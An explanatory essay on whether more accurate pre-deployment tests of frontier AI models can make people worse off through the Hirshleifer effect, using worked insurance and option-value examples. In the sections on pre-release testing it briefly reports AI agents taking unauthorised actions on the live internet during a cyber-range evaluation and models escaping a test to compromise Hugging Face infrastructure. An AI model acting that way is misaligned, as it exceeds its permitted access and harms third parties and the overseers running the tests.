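# Can more accurate tests of frontier AI models make people worse off? The Hirshleifer effect and pre-deployment evaluations

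## The question and the ideas behind it

The Hirshleifer effect, also called the early-resolution effect, is the loss of welfare that occurs when public information settles a risk before people can share that risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1971. More information can make a group worse off because each member has to deal with what the others now know, whereas a person who decides alone can simply ignore anything useless.

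The effect may bear on capability evaluations, which companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) now routinely run before releasing a model. In these evaluations, a company's staff and outside testers check what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Even if such a test were free and perfectly accurate, and everybody received the results at the same moment, the developers, their customers and their insurers might under certain conditions all prefer, before seeing the results, that nobody had run it.

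### A diagnosis that everyone can read

Suppose ten people in a village of 1,000 will fall ill this year, and nobody knows which ten. Treatment costs $100,000 per person. If every villager pays $1,000 into a common fund, the fund covers all ten bills. Most people would rather pay $1,000 for certain than face a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 bill, although the two cost the same on average. Economists call this preference risk aversion. They call the fund a form of risk-sharing, in which people who have good outcomes compensate those who have bad ones. Each villager's agreement with the fund is a contingent contract, which the parties sign before they know the outcome and whose terms depend on it.

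Now suppose the village clinic can identify the ten in advance and posts their names on its door before anyone has bought insurance. The other 990 then have no reason to buy it, and an insurer would have to charge each of the ten the full $100,000. The same people are ill and the bills still come to $1 million, but the villagers can no longer share them. If the clinic had waited until the villagers had bought insurance, the list would have done no harm.

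Ex post, once the names are posted, ten people are much worse off and 990 have saved $1,000 each. Ex ante, before anyone has read the list, all 1,000 are worse off, because each faces a small chance of a ruinous bill that the fund would have covered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a weaker conclusion from similar cases. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he uses the term "unveiling hazard" for the danger that shared knowledge undermines markets and policies that depend on shared ignorance. But he argues that if insurance served only to reduce uncertainty about future income or welfare, better prediction would do no harm, because it would remove the need for insurance along with the possibility of it. He locates the harm in the loss of insurance's other role, as a subsidy from the fortunate to the unfortunate. This understates the harm done by the clinic's list, because the villagers wanted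 cover against being among the ten, and the list reveals who the ten are before anyone can insure against that risk.

The example assumes that early knowledge has no medical benefit. If it does have one, the answer can change. If early treatment costs $20,000, the list replaces a certain payment of $1,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $20,000 bill. Every villager would then want to see the list, except the most cautious and those whom such a bill would ruin.

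People sometimes turn down free information about their health. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, cites a survey of families with a hereditary cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene, in which 57 percent of those interviewed declined a free test. The possible loss of health insurance was one of the reasons listed. Because there were other reasons too, the figure does not measure the Hirshleifer effect, but the survey does show that real people have this worry.

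### Where the idea came from

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer mainly asked whether inventors need patents to reward them. His answer depended on trading profits. A person who alone knows what is coming can grow rich by trading on that knowledge at other people's expense, even when society as a whole gains nothing. People may therefore spend too much on producing information, whereas earlier economists had worried that they would spend too little.

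Hirshleifer describes the effect now named after him in a few paragraphs in the middle of the paper. He considers news that reaches everyone before markets open, and concludes that a risk-averse community "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" it. But if people can use the news to make better investments, that gain has to be weighed against the added risk, and people who have already traded to positions that suit them have no reason to fear the news.

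Hatchondo credits the economist Jacques Drèze with first seeing that information can have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with later formalizing the argument in a model of a whole market. Hirshleifer does cite a paper by Drèze and Franco Modigliani, but for a different point, about how people rank risky prospects.

The qualification about earlier trading is important because it makes the harm depend on the order of events. Hatchondo gives an example from finance. The US Federal Reserve normally announces interest rates on dates known in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates without waiting for the next scheduled meeting. The economists Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but no such increase before the two surprise cuts. If some of that trading was meant to buy protection, the surprises deprived people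 of it, though one can't tell from trading volume alone whether people were hedging or gambling.

### What happens before a release

Real evaluations in late 2026 are much messier than the free and perfect test in the puzzle. Developers test their own models under internal policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private firms such as Irregular, and research organisations such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

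Some tests consist of questions with scored answers. In uplift studies, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. To test hacking skills, they use cyber ranges, which are practice networks where the model acts on its own. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a cyber-range challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. So it is an idealisation, and sometimes a bad one, to assume that testing itself has no downsides.

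Outside testers also have limited time and access. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single access point with other testers, and it has a cap on how much they can run.

The results go to several audiences, but rarely to all of them at once. Ezell and Bucknall (2025) point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that auditors, regulators, insurers and users all need credible evidence about risk, but developers often control how that evidence is produced and who sees it. Companies also use test scores to sell their products. An employee of the coding startup Cognition told The Information that evaluations matter for "convincing customers that our products are better". The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers standard benchmarks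 a poor basis for underwriting, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

The test itself can also be secret. AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model already on the market, inside a secure computing enclave that kept the test questions and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) confidential. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with a private set of prompts. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes both cases. Such secrecy matters because the Hirshleifer effect concerns public information, which all parties have and know the others have. A score that the developer keeps to itself is private information and raises different problems.

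### Foreknowledge or discovery

Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of knowledge about the world. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that everyone will find out in due course. His example is the weather, where a forecast only gives people a head start. Discovery is the recognition of something already true but hidden, which nobody will learn by waiting. His examples include the millionth digit of π and whether an alloy is possible with a melting point so high that it would make thermonuclear power extremely cheap.

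Someone planning around the alloy has to multiply the chance that it is possible by the chance that, if it is, somebody makes it in time. If these are 50 percent and 40 percent, the chance of good news is 20 percent. The other 80 percent covers both an impossible alloy and a possible one that nobody makes in time, and the planner cannot tell which is the case. This is why Hirshleifer remarked that in discovery "no news is bad news".

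A capability evaluation can reveal something that would soon become known anyway, or something that might otherwise stay hidden. If a model writes good software, its customers will notice within days of release, so testing for this beforehand works like a weather forecast. Other capabilities come to light only when someone looks for them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models, one of them an internal research prototype, had found a previously unknown software flaw during a cyber evaluation, got onto the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brunnermeier (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that the testers were using versions that refused fewer hacking requests and lacked the commercial product's filters. With those safeguards in place, ordinary customers might never have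 seen the same behaviour.

Releasing a model to many users doesn't always settle questions about it. Risk & Insurance reports evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at offensive hacking. That evidence came from UK AISI's tests, not from customers' experience with GPT-5.5.

The distinction between foreknowledge and discovery matters for insurance. A test that yields foreknowledge only makes the news arrive earlier, so people who would have insured one another in the meantime lose the chance. When a test yields discovery, people might otherwise never have learned the news, or an attacker might have learned it first. Contracts also have to refer to something the parties can observe. Hirshleifer's traders bet on whether somebody makes the alloy because they cannot see whether it is possible. Similarly, an insurer can write a policy on a break-in or a published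 score, but hardly on an ability that nobody has measured.

The remark about silence is reversed for a dangerous capability. No news is then good news, but only mildly, because perhaps nobody looked for the capability. This does not exempt evaluations from the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer held that his conclusions about public information apply to discovery as well as foreknowledge.

### Four ways a test could do harm

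Organisations can lose insurance in the same way as the villagers. Suppose two hospitals plan to use different AI models, and neither knows which model will prove vulnerable to attack. Today they could agree to cover each other's losses. If a test published before they sign shows that only one of the models is vulnerable, they can no longer make that agreement. If both models have the same flaw, the risk is aggregate, meaning that it affects everyone in the same direction. Neither hospital could then have compensated the other, so the test destroys no insurance between them.

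A similar logic applies to bargains between rivals, which may be over power or future wealth, possibly with no court to enforce the terms. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for such deals. If two great powers each see an even chance of dominating the other, both have reason to agree on shares beforehand. Once they know which of them is stronger, that power has much less reason to agree. A test that revealed this before they reached a deal could therefore prevent one.

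Tests can also make agreements possible. Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments", in which developers agree to take specific actions, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if their systems reach certain capability thresholds. The parties need a test to show when a threshold has been reached, even though the same result could have prevented the agreement if it had arrived before they made it.

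Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, is normally a reason to test. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the best policy has two stages. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. A test destroys option value only in the less common case where publishing the result leads someone to take an irreversible step too soon. For example, a regulator who would have waited for more evidence might feel compelled by one alarming score to make a permanent rule.

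Publishing test results may also intensify the race between AI companies, a risk unrelated to insurance. Rivals learn from the results how far behind they are, and they may cut corners to catch up. In the forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* (expected value), one commenter argues that benchmarks probably speed up AI development slightly because they give companies clear targets and better measures of progress, and attract investment. This explanation is plausible, but the commenter gives no data.

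These harms are easy to confuse because the same published score could cause all of them, but they arise under different conditions. A single decision-maker with no trading partner can lose option value. Losing insurance requires at least two parties whose fortunes diverge, at least one of whom dislikes risk. Racing requires rivals, but they can be indifferent to risk. Only lost insurance and lost agreements are, strictly speaking, cases of the Hirshleifer effect.

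### How much of this is inference

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to apply the Hirshleifer effect by name to AI evaluations. In his paper for the Jackson Hole economic symposium, Brunnermeier describes the summer's evaluation incidents and, some pages later, names the effect in a passage about who takes part in financial markets, but he does not connect the two. In Wisconsin School of Business' *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026), the insurance scholar Justin Sydnor warns that AI which could predict months ahead which houses will burn would make insurance less valuable. He is discussing AI that forecasts other risks, whereas in an evaluation the uncertainty is about the AI model itself. Forethought's argument that some deals depend on shared uncertainty and must be made early or not at all is the closest in spirit, but it is about the timing of agreements, not the testing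 of models.

Applying this result to evaluations therefore takes several steps of inference, and each could fail. A model's capability has to correspond to illness in the village example. The parties must stand to gain or lose unequally from it, dislike risk, and not yet have signed any agreement. The test findings must reach all of them and be accurate enough to change the terms they would offer one another. The parties must also have little to gain by acting on the findings, since a developer who learns of a flaw in time to repair it is like the villagers with the $20,000 treatment.

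## How public news before trade destroys insurance

Whether the clinic's list made people better or worse off depended on when the names were posted and whether anyone could act on them. Hirshleifer analyzed these cases in a model economy with one good, corn, and reached a different answer in each. Later economists proved parts of his argument and also found cases in which public news helps people insure one another.

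### Corn in good years and bad

In Hirshleifer's numerical example, each person has 100 units of corn today. Next year each will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad, and all agree that a good year has a 60 percent chance. People can trade claims on next year's corn that each pay one unit in one kind of year and nothing in the other. Hirshleifer assumes logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion in which equal percentage changes matter equally, so going from 50 units to 100 adds as much satisfaction as going from 100 to 200. Each person's expected utility is ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80, or 9.5370.

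Suppose an outsider now announces which kind of year is coming. If the year will be good, the price of a claim on good-year corn jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 units of today's corn, and claims on bad-year corn become worthless. If it will be bad, the price of a bad-year claim rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Nobody's consumption changes, because everyone owns the same things and wants the same trades, which leaves nobody to trade with. Utility is 9.9035 after good news and 8.9873 after bad news, and the weighted average is still 9.5370. The announcement is therefore worth nothing to the community, although one person who learned the news secretly could reach a utility of 10.2100 by trading with neighbours who did not know it.

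Next, Hirshleifer lets people's holdings differ. News of a good year now enriches those who hold a lot of good-year corn. It also keeps anyone who was about to buy claims to bad-year corn from wasting their wealth on them. But nobody knows beforehand what the news will be, so the prospect of an announcement adds a risk to people's wealth on top of the existing uncertainty about the harvest. Hirshleifer calls this a distributive risk, and it is why his risk-averse community would pay to prevent the announcement.

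The harm disappears if people have already traded to the positions they want before the news arrives. Hirshleifer considered this the more reasonable assumption, because in practice people trade and produce information at the same time. The economist Marshall, whom Hatchondo quotes, made the same distinction and wrote that people who cannot insure beforehand would pay "to suppress the news or to delay its arrival".

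In the last case, people can use the news to plan production as well as to trade. Each person may give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive if the year is good or if it is bad. Without news, everyone prepares for a bad year, when corn is scarce and claims on it cost more, whereas news lets them prepare for the year that is coming. Expected utility rises from 9.5392 to 9.5467, equivalent to about 0.4 percent more corn in both years. These people are identical, so they lose no insurance and keep the whole gain. People who owned different things would have to weigh the gain against the distributive risk.

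### Two companies and one model

Hirshleifer gave no figures for people whose fortunes diverge, but an example with AI companies shows how large the loss can be. Suppose company A has built its product on a forthcoming AI model, and company B sells a competing service that doesn't use it. If the model proves strong, A will have 150 and B will have 50. If it proves weak, the amounts will be reversed. Both outcomes are equally likely, and both companies' owners have logarithmic utility.

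Before anyone tests the model, the companies can sign a contingent contract under which A pays B 50 if the model is strong and B pays A 50 if it is weak. Each then has 100 for certain instead of an even gamble between 150 and 50. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a company values as highly as the gamble. With logarithmic utility, an even gamble between x and y has a certainty equivalent of √(xy), because ½ ln x + ½ ln y = ln √(xy). For 150 and 50 this is 86.6, so the contract is worth 13.4 to each company.

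Now suppose somebody publishes a test of the model before the companies sign. The test has accuracy q, meaning it reports the true state with probability q, whichever state that is. It reports "strong" half the time, and after such a report both companies put the probability of a strong model at q.

They can still insure each other against the remaining doubt, but on different terms. A claim to one unit of income if the model is strong now costs q, and a claim to one unit if it is weak costs 1 − q. At those prices each company wants the same income in both states, and this is feasible because the two of them always have 200 in total. A's prospects are therefore worth

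150q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 100q,

and A exchanges them for that sum, for certain. After a report of "weak", the same calculation gives A 50q + 150(1 − q), or 150 − 100q. B's position is the mirror image. Before the report comes out, then, each company faces an even gamble between these two sums, and its certainty equivalent is

√((50 + 100q)(150 − 100q)).

The table gives the results for six levels of accuracy. Its last column shows how much the companies would have to gain by acting on the test to make up for the lost insurance.

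| Accuracy of the test | Income after good news | Income after bad news | Certainty equivalent | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100.0 | 0% |
| 60% | 110 | 90 | 99.5 | 0.5% |
| 70% | 120 | 80 | 98.0 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 130 | 70 | 95.4 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 140 | 60 | 91.7 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 150 | 50 | 86.6 | 15.5% |

A test with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so it changes nothing. A perfect test leaves the companies where they would be without contracts. *Introduction and Traditional Models of Capital Markets* (Jiang 2023) gives the same result for two farmers, each of whom has 3,000 in a different state of the world and nothing in the other. If they don't know the state, they trade until each has 1,500 in both states. If they learn the state before trading, one of them has nothing to offer, so they don't trade.

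Some insurance is still possible between these extremes. With a 70 percent test, A can still swap an uncertain 150 or 50 for a sure 120 or 80, depending on the report. But the companies can no longer insure against the difference between 120 and 80.

The harm grows faster than accuracy. If d is the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half, the formula simplifies to 100√(1 − d²), and the loss is roughly 50d². Each company loses 0.5 when accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, but about 5 when it rises from 90 to 100 percent. Rough tests therefore do little damage to insurance, even when their results are published before trade.

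The size of the loss also depends on the stakes and on how much the owners dislike risk. If the two incomes were 110 and 90, a perfect test would cost each company only 0.5. With the original incomes, if the owners' relative risk aversion (the usual measure of how much people dislike risk) were 3 instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies, the perfect test would reduce the certainty equivalent to 67.1. Many large companies belong to diversified investors. An investor with equal stakes in A and B already has an income that doesn't depend on the model, and so loses nothing from the test. The people and firms with the most to lose are those whose livelihood depends on one outcome, such as founders, employees and small firms.

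### Earlier contracts, shared losses and useful results

If A and B sign their contract before the test, each ends up with 100 however accurate the test is, and any practical benefit of the test is added to this. But the contract has to be enforceable, because after a perfect test reports "strong", A knows it will owe B 50 and would be better off if it could back out.

Suppose instead that both companies have built on the model, so each has 150 if the model is strong and 50 if it is weak. Each company's certainty equivalent is then 86.6, whether or not the model is tested. The companies are worse off than if they could insure each other, but the test didn't cause this. Like the two hospitals whose models share a flaw, they face the same risk and so can't insure each other against it, with or without a test.

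Many real risks are partly shared. Suppose A still has 150 or 50, while B has 100 whatever happens. The total is now 250 if the model is strong and 150 if it is weak, so somebody has to bear some risk. With logarithmic utility, each company ends up with a fixed share of the total, equal to the average of the shares it owns in the two states. A owns 60 percent of the total in the strong state and a third in the weak state, so its share is about 47 percent. A therefore consumes about 117 or 70, which it values as much as a certain 90.4. B values its share as much as a certain 103.3. If a perfect test is published before they trade, these values fall to 86.6 for A and 100 for B. B loses even though its income never depended on the model, because it had been earning a reward for taking on part of A's risk, much as an insurer would.

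The companies may also be able to act on the results. If doing so raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g in both states, it multiplies the certainty equivalent by 1 + g. The test breaks even when this raises the certainty equivalent to 100. The last column of the table shows the g required, which is about 2.1 percent for a 70 percent test, 9.1 percent for a 90 percent test and 15.5 percent for a perfect one.

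A more accurate test should be a better guide to action, so g will probably rise with accuracy. Suppose g rises linearly from zero for a test no better than a coin toss to 10 percent for a perfect test. A 70 percent accurate test then leaves each company with the equivalent of 101.9, which is better than having no test. A 90 percent accurate test leaves them with 99.0 and a perfect one with 95.3, which are both worse than having no test. The companies do best when accuracy is about 69 percent, and above about 86 percent they would rather not have the test. So a more accurate test can make people worse off than a less accurate one, even if the less accurate one was worth having. But the 10 percent is only an assumption. A perfect test would be better than no test if its g were above 15.5 percent, and the gain could easily be larger than that where a developer learns of a dangerous flaw in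 time to fix it.

The example also assumes that both companies share the gain equally. If only A can use the results, B loses its insurance and gains nothing unless A compensates it.

### When everyone loses

The two companies in the example have identical preferences and opposite fortunes, but Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved a much more general version of the result. If people share risks in competitive markets and trade after the information arrives, better information makes everyone worse off when the economy has a representative agent. This means that the whole economy's demand for income in each state is the same as that of one hypothetical person who owns all the wealth.

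Hatchondo, summarizing Schlee, adds two other conditions under which better information typically hurts everyone. The first is that there is no aggregate risk, as with A and B, who always have 200 between them. The second is that some people are risk-neutral. A large insurer that doesn't mind risk would sell A full cover at a fair price, and an early test would take that cover away. The insurer would break even with or without the test, so the loss would fall on A.

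Schlee's representative agent is indifferent to the information, even though everyone in the economy dislikes it. In the example, this hypothetical person owns both companies and has 200 in either state, so a test of the AI model makes no difference to them. Schlee warns that an economic model built around such an agent may seriously misjudge the effects of better information in an economy with both production and risk-sharing, even if it works well otherwise. Anyone who judged AI evaluations only by their effect on total income would make the same mistake, since the total can stay the same while both companies are worse off.

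### Risks that nobody can insure

Schlee's results apply to complete markets, where people can trade claims on every outcome that matters to them. Real markets are incomplete. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) shows that news then has a second effect, which can outweigh the lost insurance. If the news leaves some uncertainty, people can choose investments that suit what remains. Gottardi and Rahi call this the Blackwell effect, after David Blackwell, who studied the value of information to a person deciding alone.

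Their example has two traders, two assets and four equally likely states. The traders' incomes depend on two separate risks, and each risk moves their incomes in opposite directions, so with enough assets they could insure each other fully. With only two assets, they can insure against most of one risk and none of the other.

To illustrate the trade-off with Gottardi and Rahi's formulas, suppose the risk that traders can partly insure is twice as large as the one they cannot. In the model, the value of insurance rises with the square of the risk, so if full cover against the small risk is worth 1, full cover against the large risk is worth 4. For one choice of asset payoffs, traders with no news get 90 percent of the value of covering the large risk, which is 3.6 out of a possible 5 for covering both risks.

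Suppose public news settles the large risk before they trade. They can no longer insure against that risk, so they lose the 3.6. But only two states remain possible, so two assets are enough to insure fully against the small risk. That insurance is worth 1, which leaves them worse off by 2.6 overall. If the news settles the small risk instead, they lose nothing, since they could never insure against it. With only two states left, they can now insure fully against the large risk, which raises their total from 3.6 to 4. So the traders should pay to suppress news about the large risk and to publish news about the small one.

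A test of an AI model therefore cannot destroy insurance that nobody sells. If hospitals can insure against a break-in but not against a model misreading scans, a test that shows whether the model misreads them does no harm to the hospitals' insurance, and it may make the remaining risk easier to insure.

Gottardi and Rahi also prove a general theorem, which shows that little can be concluded without such details. When markets are incomplete enough, almost every economy has some small change in public information that makes everyone better off, another that makes everyone worse off, and others that produce every other pattern of winners and losers. The theorem requires the number of states to be at least twice the number of assets multiplied by the number of people, and the number of assets to be at least the number of people minus one. Two people and two assets would require eight states,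 so their own four-state example illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet its conditions. The theorem also covers changes that replace one signal with another that is neither better nor worse, so it doesn't show that a more accurate test could either help or hurt in every economy. It also gives no method for telling good changes from bad ones.

Another of their theorems shows that the harm comes from how prices and bargains adjust to the news, not from the knowledge itself. When markets are incomplete, a planner with only the same assets and news as the traders can almost always use a change in information to make everyone better off. In the example where news settles the large risk, the planner tells the traders to keep the investments they would have made without the news and adds the ones that insure the small risk, which yields 4.6 out of 5. The traders don't reach this outcome by themselves,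 because once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to go through with the old trade.

In *Incomplete Risk Sharing Arrangements and the Value of Information*, Eckwert and Zilcha (1999) suggest as a rule of thumb that, in economies with production, information tends to be worth less the more efficiently people already share the large risks to the economy. They also found that information can have negative value where no markets for sharing risk exist, so news can do harm even where there is no insurance.

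### Promises that people can break

A contract signed before the test protects A and B only if the winner pays. *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) studies what happens when nobody can force the winner to pay. In its model, each household has either a high or a low income in each period, and those with a high income support those with a low one. Any household may quit the arrangement, but it must then live on its own income permanently. A household is most tempted to quit when it has a high income now and expects another next period.

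Each household also receives two signals about its next income, a public one that everyone sees and a private one that only the household sees. If only one of these signals is informative, making it more accurate does harm, as Hirshleifer would predict. But if the private signals are accurate enough, more accurate public signals make everyone better off, as judged before any signals arrive.

Public news reduces insurance because of how it affects the households closest to leaving the arrangement. In the simplest version of the model, the arrangement cannot depend on private signals, so it has to be generous enough to keep high-income households whose private news is good. Suppose first that private signals carry no information. A household that starts with even odds of a high income will raise its estimate to 70 percent after good public news that is 70 percent accurate, and lower it to 30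 percent after bad public news. The two changes are the same size, but households with good news already consume more, so an extra unit of consumption benefits them less. Keeping them therefore takes more consumption than those with bad news are willing to give up, which leaves less for the poor.

If private signals are 90 percent accurate, a household with good private news already puts its chance of a high income at 90 percent. Good public news raises this only to about 95 percent, whereas bad public news lowers it to about 79 percent. Bad public news therefore weakens the temptation to leave more than good public news strengthens it, so the arrangement can pass more on to the poor. In Denderski and Stoltenberg's numerical illustration, the two effects cancel out when private signals are about 70 percent accurate.

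Their proof covers arrangements in which payments depend only on the current period. They also assume that the temptation to leave limits how much people share, and that some sharing is possible. In two-period calculations, they found the same pattern when payments could depend on the past and when households could be induced to reveal their private signals. The published version, *Risk sharing with private and public information* (2020), keeps the main result.

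Denderski and Stoltenberg also applied the model to 70 countries, treating them as households that insure one another against national downturns. They estimated that in every group of countries, private information was accurate enough for better public data to help. The benefit was about ten times larger when governments disclosed what they already knew than when the International Monetary Fund improved its forecasts.

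The analogy with AI companies is fairly close in one respect, because a developer usually knows more about its own models than anyone else does. If several developers agreed to cover one another's losses and each could leave, a public test might hold the group together by showing that some members had less reason to leave than they could otherwise claim. But the result depends on a continuing arrangement. A and B deal with each other only once, so the threat of losing future insurance would not stop whichever of them owed money from refusing to pay.

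### Disagreement and surprise

All the results so far assume that people agree about the odds until the news arrives. Hirshleifer thought disagreement was probably more important in practice than the fear of distributive risk, and that it worked in the opposite direction. People who disagree each expect the news to prove them right, so they are too eager to pay for it. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several such owners would gladly share the cost, even though they cannot all be right. AI developers who are each convinced that their own model is best have a similar reason to pay for public comparisons.

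Disagreement can also prevent people from insuring one another. In Hatchondo's own model, everyone owns a share in a risky asset, and richer people mind risk less, so the poor ought to sell their shares to the rich. But nobody knows how many people are poor. Each poor person takes their own poverty as a sign that many others are poor too, and concludes that the asset is a bargain because so many people are selling. The rich infer the opposite, so the poor keep risk that they should sell. More accurate information brings their beliefs closer together and restores trade, and the benefit can outweigh the Hirshleifer effect. If A and B had failed to agree on a contract because each was sure it knew how strong the model would be, a moderately accurate test might help them reach one.

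People may also fail to think of an outcome, which is different from believing it unlikely. Galanis (2016), in *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness*, examines this in complete markets where everyone is aware of the same things. He shows by example that public information can then make some people strictly better off at others' expense, whereas in Hirshleifer's and Schlee's results everyone loses. What people are aware of varies from state to state, so their awareness is a clue to the state they are in. They misread this clue, and not all in the same way, so opportunities to share risk disappear. Galanis also shows that a condition he calls Conditional Independence is enough to restore the standard result that everyone loses.

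Signing a contract before the test is of little use if the test reveals an ability nobody had thought to ask about. A and B could write a contract about whether the model is strong because both had that question in mind, but no earlier contract would have mentioned an ability that neither had imagined.

### Self-protection without a contract

Gaballo and Ordoñez model both the benefit and the harm of public news in *The Two Faces of Information*. In their model, people have no insurance contracts with one another but can protect themselves in two ways. They can react to a shock (self-insurance), which public information helps them do, or trade risky assets with one another (market insurance), which becomes harder once everyone knows about the shock. Where market insurance works better, public information is undesirable for society even if it is free and precise.

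A hospital that learns its chosen AI model is easy to attack can insure itself in this sense by switching to another model. The value of switching is one source of the gain g in the two-company example. Switching is most valuable when other models are available and the hospital hasn't yet rebuilt its systems around the one it chose.

But Gaballo and Ordoñez also find that people trade too little risk even without public information, because each of them ignores the benefit that their trading brings to everyone else. Someone who withheld a test result to protect the insurance market might therefore give up the result's practical benefits and still find that few people had bought insurance.

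## Option value and decisions that can still change

In the example of companies A and B, g stood for the gain from everything people can do with a test result apart from insuring one another. Much of that gain comes from decisions that are still open, above all whether to release a model. A developer that decides alone loses nothing when an accurate test leaves it with no reason to wait. A loss can arise when a rival acts on the same result, or when a regulator acts on it and cannot reverse the decision.

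### Deciding alone

Gottardi and Rahi named one of the benefits of news in incomplete markets after David Blackwell, who worked out in the early 1950s when one test is better than another for everyone who might use it. Suppose a test of an AI model is 90 percent accurate. Reversing a quarter of its reports at random would make it only 70 percent accurate. Statisticians call the noisier version a garbling of the original. Blackwell proved that a person who maximises expected utility does at least as well on average with the original as with the garbling, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one test is at least as useful as another in every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

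Anyone who has the 90 percent test can add random errors to its results and then act as they would have with the 70 percent test. They can also ignore the result. Since every old plan remains available, better information cannot lower the expected value of the best plan. A particular decision can still turn out badly, because even a good test sometimes classifies a dangerous model as safe.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents Blackwell's ranking as a partial order because it leaves some pairs of tests unranked. Suppose one test catches every dangerous model but also flags half of the safe ones, while another never flags a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones. Neither is a garbling of the other, and which is more useful depends on the decision. "More accurate" has a clear meaning for tests with a single error rate, like those in the worked examples here,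 but not for every pair of real evaluations.

The result also depends on three conditions, any of which an AI evaluation can break. The test must use no money, time or other resources, including the time it takes to deal with the results. Nobody else may change their behaviour because of the test. And the person must choose the best action after seeing each result, instead of following a rule set in advance. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) centres on this last condition.

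### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how to decide about irreversible actions such as building on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what each use of the land is worth. The planner can still choose between them only if the land was preserved in the first period, because development cannot be undone.

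Analysts used to miss this by replacing the uncertain future values with their averages and deciding once and for all. Fisher admits that he did so himself. The amount they overlooked is

E[max(development, preservation)] − max(E[development], E[preservation]),

where E is the average over everything the planner might learn. This is the option value, which environmental economists also call quasi-option value. It is never negative, because the average of the better of two outcomes is at least as large as the better of the two averages. It also has nothing to do with risk aversion, whereas the losses of A and B came entirely from their dislike of risk.

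OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example of a planner deciding whether to preserve or clear a forest. If the planner waits to learn the forest's value, clearing it yields 140, while preserving it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. The planner therefore preserves it in the first case and clears it in the second. At even odds, waiting would be worth 230, compared with 190 for a promise to preserve the forest whatever happens.

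Fisher interprets option value as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open. That information is worth nothing to someone who can no longer choose, and postponing a decision is worthwhile only for someone who expects to learn something. The OECD makes the related point that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the uncertainty. If a model's dangerous abilities come to light only when somebody looks for them, holding the model back for a year therefore has option value only if somebody tests it during that time.

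Delay can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's example, postponing costly controls on global warming keeps money available but lets the warming continue. A developer that holds back a model useful for defending computers faces a similar problem if attackers will soon have one like it.

The OECD found few attempts to measure option value. In one, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forest's value.

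### A decision about release

Suppose a developer believes that a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Releasing it yields 100 if it is safe and −150 if it is dangerous, so an immediate release has an expected value of −25. Without a test, the developer holds the model back and gets 0. (The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not the harm already done. If it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model either.)

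If a test of accuracy q reports "safe", release is worth

100q − 150(1 − q) = 250q − 150,

which is positive only if q is above 60 percent. The test reports "safe" half the time, and otherwise the developer holds the model back. The test is therefore worth 125q − 75, or 12.5 at 70 percent accuracy, 37.5 at 90 percent and 50 at 100 percent. Below 60 percent it is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back whatever the test reported.

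Now suppose the developer can wait a year, after which everyone will know whether the model is safe, and that the delay reduces the gain from a safe model by a tenth. Waiting then yields 90 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 45. The table compares a developer that must decide today using only the test to one that can also wait.

| Accuracy of the test | Value if the developer must decide now | Value if it may also wait | Premium for being able to wait |
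|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 70% | 12.5 | 45 | 32.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 45 | 7.5 |
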